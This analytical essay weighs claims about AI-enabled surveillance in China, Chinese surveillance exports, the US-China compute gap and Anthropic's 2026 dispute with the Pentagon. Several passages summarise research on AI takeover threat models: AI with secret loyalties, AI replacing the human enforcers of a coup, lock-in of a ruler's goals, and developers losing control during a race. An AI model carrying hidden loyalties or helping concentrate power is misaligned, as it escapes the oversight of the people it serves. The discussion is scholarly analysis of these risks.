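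On 7 December the government dropped most of its pandemic restrictions, while the police went on detaining people who had taken part in the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash". The term stretches their argument, because Beijing relaxed its disease rules but kept searching for protesters. Besides the protests, the government faced pressure from a weak economy and a variant it couldn't contain. Still, the episode is strong evidence that a heavily monitored population can act together. It also supports the weaker claim that surveillance makes acting together more dangerous. Gardels writes in *Where There Is Connectivity There Is Surveillance* that after the pandemic the state went on to use the same surveillance tools for political monitoring.

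People in China still protest often. The China Dissent Monitor, run by the American group Freedom House, recorded 1,392 incidents in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Many were local disputes over wages, housing or land. Such counts miss protests if censors erase the evidence before anyone records it, and they don't directly test Andersen's claim, which is about large-scale organisation. No national opposition movement has appeared, but the Communist Party was already preventing that without AI. In 1998, for example, it jailed leading members of the new China Democracy Party.

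### What police get from face recognition

The best statistical evidence for Andersen's view comes from *AI-tocracy*, a paper by four economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). *AI-tocracy* compares 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, of which 28,023 were between face-recognition companies and the police or other security bodies. The incidents come from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. One 2018 contract required a system in Heilongjiang province to cover at least 30 million people.

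The economists found that local police bought more face recognition in the quarter after unrest. It was harder to measure whether the technology worked, because police tend to buy it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, since fine weather brings people onto the streets and makes unrest more likely regardless of what the police have bought. Such weather led to less additional unrest in places where the police had already accumulated more of the technology. Face recognition bought by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, so the result probably isn't just due to richer or more modern places being calmer.

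This is good evidence that the technology helps suppress unrest, but not that it predicts who will rebel. People may stay at home because they expect the police to recognise them. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. Beraja and colleagues also say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI "yet".

Andersen's premise is that AI lets Xi do without the manpower Mao needed. The economists found that police departments that bought more face recognition went on to hire fewer officers. One of them, David Yang, said in *The AI-Surveillance Symbiosis in China*, a discussion at the Washington research institute CSIS, that a larger share of police also moved to desk jobs. AI does seem to save some labour, but these departments still employ officers.

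In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that the party controls dissent mainly through organisation and human labour. Most of the system he describes is older than AI. Party committees coordinate the police, the secret services and local officials, and party members are in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods throughout the country. Using local records, Pei estimates that around one percent of the population serve as informers.

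Informers make up about one percent of China's population, and the 99 percent test happens to wrongly flag the same share, so there would be about one informer for every false alarm. Many informers report little of use, but with so many of them the state may be able to manage a list that would overwhelm an ordinary police force. The organisation Pei describes could make crude software useful, though the party still depends on millions of people to do what it asks.

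### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

A ruler needs soldiers, police, informers and officials to suppress dissent, and they can refuse. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and a court sent him to prison. A regime can survive one such refusal, but not thousands at once. Researchers in AI governance worry that this check on rulers would disappear if machines could do the work of the people who might refuse.

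Iran's regime had AI surveillance but still needed people who were willing to shoot protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how AI cameras meant to enforce the dress code for women failed to stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a leader, or a small group with control of advanced AI, could seize power by using it to replace the people whose cooperation past coups needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route. States look after their citizens partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could reduce that need even if nobody plans a coup.

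Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, applies the worry to China in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines AI reading billions of conversations to find disloyalty and stamp it out before it grows, which is very similar to what Andersen predicts. He also argues that what human enforcers are willing to do currently limits autocrats. None of these arguments depends on Andersen's reporting, because they concern future AI that can do most of what people do. Andersen comes closest to them when he asks Yi about a billion robot soldiers.

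Improving surveillance is therefore very different from fully replacing human enforcers. China has cameras that identify people and software that selects whom officials should visit, but it still needs the officials. An intermediate stage is software that checks whether enforcers are obeying, which Xinjiang's police app already does in a small way. This makes refusing orders riskier but still possible.

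Full replacement would also ease the threshold dilemma. False alarms are a problem mainly because they waste police time and make people angry. Machines could follow up millions of alarms, and public anger would be less dangerous to a ruler if it could no longer spread to his soldiers.

Even then, a regime might not last forever, because dictators die and their successors can change course, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could prevent such changes by preserving a ruler's goals and enforcing them indefinitely. This is the most speculative part of the case, since it requires machines that can run and defend a state and keep the same aims as circumstances change.

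In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform institutions quickly. They argue that organisations take decades to adopt powerful technologies, and that people can decide how much control to give AI. They also warn that keeping advanced AI in a few trusted hands could concentrate power. Slow adoption would give people time to resist, but a security service in a one-party state may adopt AI faster than a hospital or a bank.

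A ruler who replaced his soldiers with machines would also have to trust the machines and the engineers who built them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat AI with secret loyalties as one of the main dangers, and an autocrat has as much reason to fear it as anyone. They suggest that developers should build AI that refuses to help with a coup, which would put something like Yi's imagined refusal into the software. That safeguard would be less effective in China, where the party already commands the army and writes the laws, so a machine that obeyed the law would generally obey the party.

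## Exports of surveillance technology and the dispute over who should lead in AI

In the last step of his argument, Andersen expected Chinese firms to sell complete surveillance systems to dictators abroad within a few years. In 2020 they were mostly selling "safe cities", packages of cameras, networks and command centres for city police. His examples included a project to put cameras on Singapore's lampposts, for which Chinese companies had only bid, and a platform to run Egypt's new capital, for which Egypt hadn't yet named a vendor.

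### How an export deal works

Chinese companies that sell surveillance technology abroad have usually grown through police contracts at home. In *China's Surveillance Ecosystem & The Global Spread Of Its Tools* (2022), Jili explains that the Chinese government invests in surveillance both to control its own people and to become a world leader in technology. The contracts also give companies data, such as street-camera footage, to train their software on. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues report that firms become more likely to export after winning these contracts.

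China often lends buyers the money for surveillance technology, as it did for Ecuador's $240 million camera system and for equipment in Bolivia. The vendor then installs the cameras and the command centre, and the operators may receive training. Mozur, Kessel and Chan (2019), in *Made in China, Exported to the World*, counted 18 countries using Chinese monitoring systems and 36 that had received training in topics like "public opinion guidance", a term that usually means censorship.

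When a government buys a surveillance system, its police can see the data, and often its intelligence service can too. The vendor's engineers may also have access. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. Sometimes the data go to China. Le Monde reported in 2018 that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had sent data to Shanghai every night for five years. China denied the report.

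Michael Kratsios told Andersen that China can also demand access to a country's networks when that country needs to refinance its loans. This is plausible, but the article gives no example, and Kratsios was speaking for a government that wanted other countries to stop buying from Huawei.

### Zimbabwe, Ecuador and Serbia

In 2018 Zimbabwe signed a deal with CloudWalk, a Guangzhou start-up, for a national face database and for surveillance systems at airports, railways and bus stations (Scharre 2023, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*). Andersen reports that Zimbabwe had to send images of its people to CloudWalk, whose software had trouble recognising dark-skinned faces.

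At least some of this went ahead. *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (Global Voices, 2023) reports that the government spent $20 million in 2020 on the first phase of a $100 million contract with Huawei, under which CloudWalk and Hikvision would supply the face recognition. It also reports that CloudWalk was already taking voter registration data on millions of Zimbabweans and processing it in China. Evidence of a national system that picks people out at bus stations is much harder to find.

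Zimbabwe's rulers wanted such tools long before AI surveillance was available. China reportedly sold them radio jammers in the mid-2000s, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*. The jammers didn't keep Robert Mugabe in office. The army removed him in 2017, but his party stayed in power, and his successor's government signed the CloudWalk deal.

Ecuador's system, ECU-911, was fully working when Andersen wrote, with about 4,300 cameras. Mozur and colleagues found that the footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing opponents of Rafael Correa, the president who bought the system. The potential for abuse was real, but the system did not prevent mass protests in October 2019, which drove Correa's successor out of the capital for several days and made him restore fuel subsidies. It didn't keep the streets safe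 either, as Ecuador's murder rate rose roughly sevenfold between 2018 and 2023.

Stanford Rewired's *Data-Driven Diplomacy* reports that Huawei and the Serbian authorities planned more than 1,000 cameras at 800 places in Belgrade, many with face recognition. Serbian activists mapped the cameras that were installed, and the data protection commissioner found that the police had not properly assessed the risks. In 2021 and again in 2022, the government proposed a law to allow biometric surveillance, but withdrew it both times after criticism.

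Serbia then had the largest protests in its recent history. They began after a railway station canopy collapsed and killed 16 people in November 2024, and the prime minister resigned two months later. Amnesty International found in December 2024 that Serbian police and intelligence officers had unlocked activists' phones with tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and then installed Serbian-made spyware. This was the best-documented surveillance of activists in that period, and it didn't involve Huawei's cameras. Cellebrite later cut off some of its Serbian customers.

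### Whether exports keep autocrats in power

In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment published the first widely used count, which found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50, though other counts are much higher. Friedemann, in *Book review of "Surveillance State"*, notes a figure of 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions. Feldstein also found that 51 percent of advanced democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies, so the presence of the technology is little guide to how a government uses it.

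Beraja and colleagues started from Feldstein's sources and added many more, and ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. The averages below cover the 100 largest economies:

| Seller | Deals per mature democracy | Deals per autocracy or weak democracy |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
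| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies signed more than twice as many deals to buy the technology as other countries did. Even in autocracies and weak democracies, China made only about a quarter of the sales.

Because richer countries buy more of everything, the economists compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and adjusted for each buyer's wealth and distance. On that comparison, China was still about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such pattern in American sales, or in China's sales of other advanced technologies.

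Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, though the estimate is fairly imprecise. Their purchases didn't rise in the years before unrest, which suggests that unrest prompts the buying. They also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

The effects of a purchase are much less clear. Elections became less free and fair in countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues don't think the purchases caused this. They suggest that a government seeking more control buys the technology and weakens elections at the same time. The decline also appears among countries that bought from the United States, though that estimate is less precise, so the seller may not matter much.

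The comparison that comes closest to testing Andersen's fear of permanent autocracy groups autocracies and weak democracies by how much Chinese surveillance AI they bought during unrest. One of the 21 that bought an above-average amount became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in five.

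In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter found that technology transfers from Huawei led to more digital repression in autocracies, but found no such effect in democracies. This is better evidence for Andersen than the trade data alone because it covers repression after purchase, although more censorship and spying don't necessarily make a government harder to remove.

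Several governments that Andersen lists as customers have since lost power. Protesters forced out Sri Lanka's president in 2022, and voters removed the governing parties of Zambia in 2021, Mauritius in 2024 and Bolivia in 2025. Uganda fits his argument better. It was spending $126 million on Huawei cameras, and after deadly protests in November 2020 the police said they had used the cameras to track down suspects. Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, won another term in January 2026. But he also had soldiers on the streets and the internet shut down, so little of his success can be attributed to the cameras. None of these countries had the complete system Andersen predicted, so his claim about it remains largely untested.

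### Who wants the technology, and who else sells it

Andersen describes the trade as driven mainly by China. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, gives more weight to conditions in the buying countries. A mayor who faces a high murder rate may want cameras to reduce crime, and a Chinese package that comes with a loan is easy to choose. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the buyers include Ecuador, South Africa and Singapore, as well as many countries that Freedom House ranks as "not free".

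The vendors do encourage bigger ambitions. *Proposition: Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated*, a debate in the magazine Reason, quotes a Huawei report that says AI could "predict potential criminal activity" from video and from government data on people's identity, economic status and acquaintances. That is close to what Andersen feared, but the report is marketing material.

Pakistan is a recent example of a country supplied by both Chinese and Western companies. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that the country's new internet firewall used technology from Geedge, the Chinese company whose files leaked that year, and components from the American company Niagara Networks and the French company Thales. A separate system for tapping phones came from Utimaco, a German firm. Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar also appear in the Geedge files as customers.

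Surveillance technology has also flowed into China. In the same month, the Associated Press reported that American companies, including IBM, had helped design the Chinese police's surveillance systems in the first place. If Chinese firms stopped exporting, some autocrats would pay more or wait longer, but most could probably find another seller.

### Whether America still leads

Developers outside China have so far built the most intelligent machines, as Andersen hoped they would. In 2020 he reported that industry analysts expected America to keep its lead for at least a decade, while he thought Chinese supremacy might be "within range" by 2030. The analysts' forecast has held for six years, although the lead is narrow.

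The commentator Michael Parekh wrote in November 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, previously three to six months, was growing to about nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper figure. Both link the change to American restrictions on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

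The gap in computing power is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power supply from the rooftop cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips it probably contained. They calculated that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

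Comparing two sites could mislead if China had more of them, but national production supports the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Andersen had suggested that China might leapfrog its rivals because everyone was designing specialised AI chips for the first time, but this hasn't happened. The Huawei chip that fills most of the Inner Mongolian site has about three-quarters of the computing power of an Nvidia H100.

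Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, this gives them the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, or 12 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site, and could give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027. But Parekh reports that Washington moved in November to cut off this access too. China's main advantage is electricity. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Tian and Wen (2026) think it could help China narrow the gap. Supremacy by 2030 isn't impossible, but it looks less likely than the closeness of the models suggests.

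The lead in AI may matter less for surveillance than Andersen implies. Every deal that Beraja and colleagues counted took place while America was ahead. A police force doesn't need the world's best model to match a face with an identity card. More ambitious systems need more computing power, as Geedge's engineers found when they ran short of chips. Export controls may therefore slow down prediction but do little to limit camera surveillance.

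### The case for a democratic lead, and the reply

The stronger reason to want democracies ahead is that future AI could fight wars or do most human work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the best-known people making this case, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that if China can't get millions of advanced chips, only America and its allies will have the most powerful models, at least for a while. Since AI can help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one.

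In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. He has a commercial interest, since chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, but that doesn't make his argument wrong. Some researchers fear that an AI-run autocracy could last for generations. If they are right, a one-party state getting such AI first would be very bad.

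Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the higher the stakes, the worse an AI race becomes as a way to protect freedom. If superintelligent AI really would give its owner decisive power, they argue, a rival facing lasting defeat has every reason to attack or sabotage the project before it succeeds. They also think that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a government that won the race could use the AI to escape democratic limits at home.

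I find this persuasive against an all-out race but less so against chip controls, which can slow one side without the other speeding up. Katzke and Futerman propose cooperation instead, which depends on China and America each being able to check what the other is building. A modest lead could help with that if America used the time for safety and negotiation rather than only to get further ahead.

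### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The argument for a democratic lead assumes that democracies will restrain their own use of AI. Andersen made this claim cautiously, writing that American institutions "stand some chance of resistance". Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is a useful test of that assumption, because the government wanted Anthropic to drop a limit on mass surveillance and Anthropic refused.

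Anthropic's models already ran on the military's classified networks, but its contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In an interview transcript reposted by Versolexis, Amodei said the company accepted 98 or 99 percent of what the military wanted to do. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

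Amodei refused on 26 February. He said that "lawful" was a weak limit because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could now assemble these scattered records into a picture of anybody's life. Andersen feared that data would be combined in the same way in China, and much of this may be legal in America.

Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump then told the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. In March Hegseth formally declared the company's model Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and the Pentagon ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days. OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, which it said also excluded domestic mass surveillance.

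In the summer a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from performing tasks the military considered authorised.

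That reasoning is a problem for anyone who hopes AI developers will build models that refuse to help with abuses of power. If the Pentagon can treat possible refusal as a security risk, it can replace the companies most likely to build such models with more compliant ones. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear the case because it has reversed similar rulings for the government three times since 2018.

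Andersen's "some chance" seems about right. Anthropic refused in public, stayed in business and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company that defied the security services could not expect to do any of these things. But until Congress changes the law on buying personal data, Anthropic's refusal protects Americans only while the government's other suppliers hold to similar limits.

The clause that Anthropic fought for also protected only Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. Most of the "free people everywhere" in Andersen's closing line therefore get no protection from the clause, and they can't vote in American elections either.
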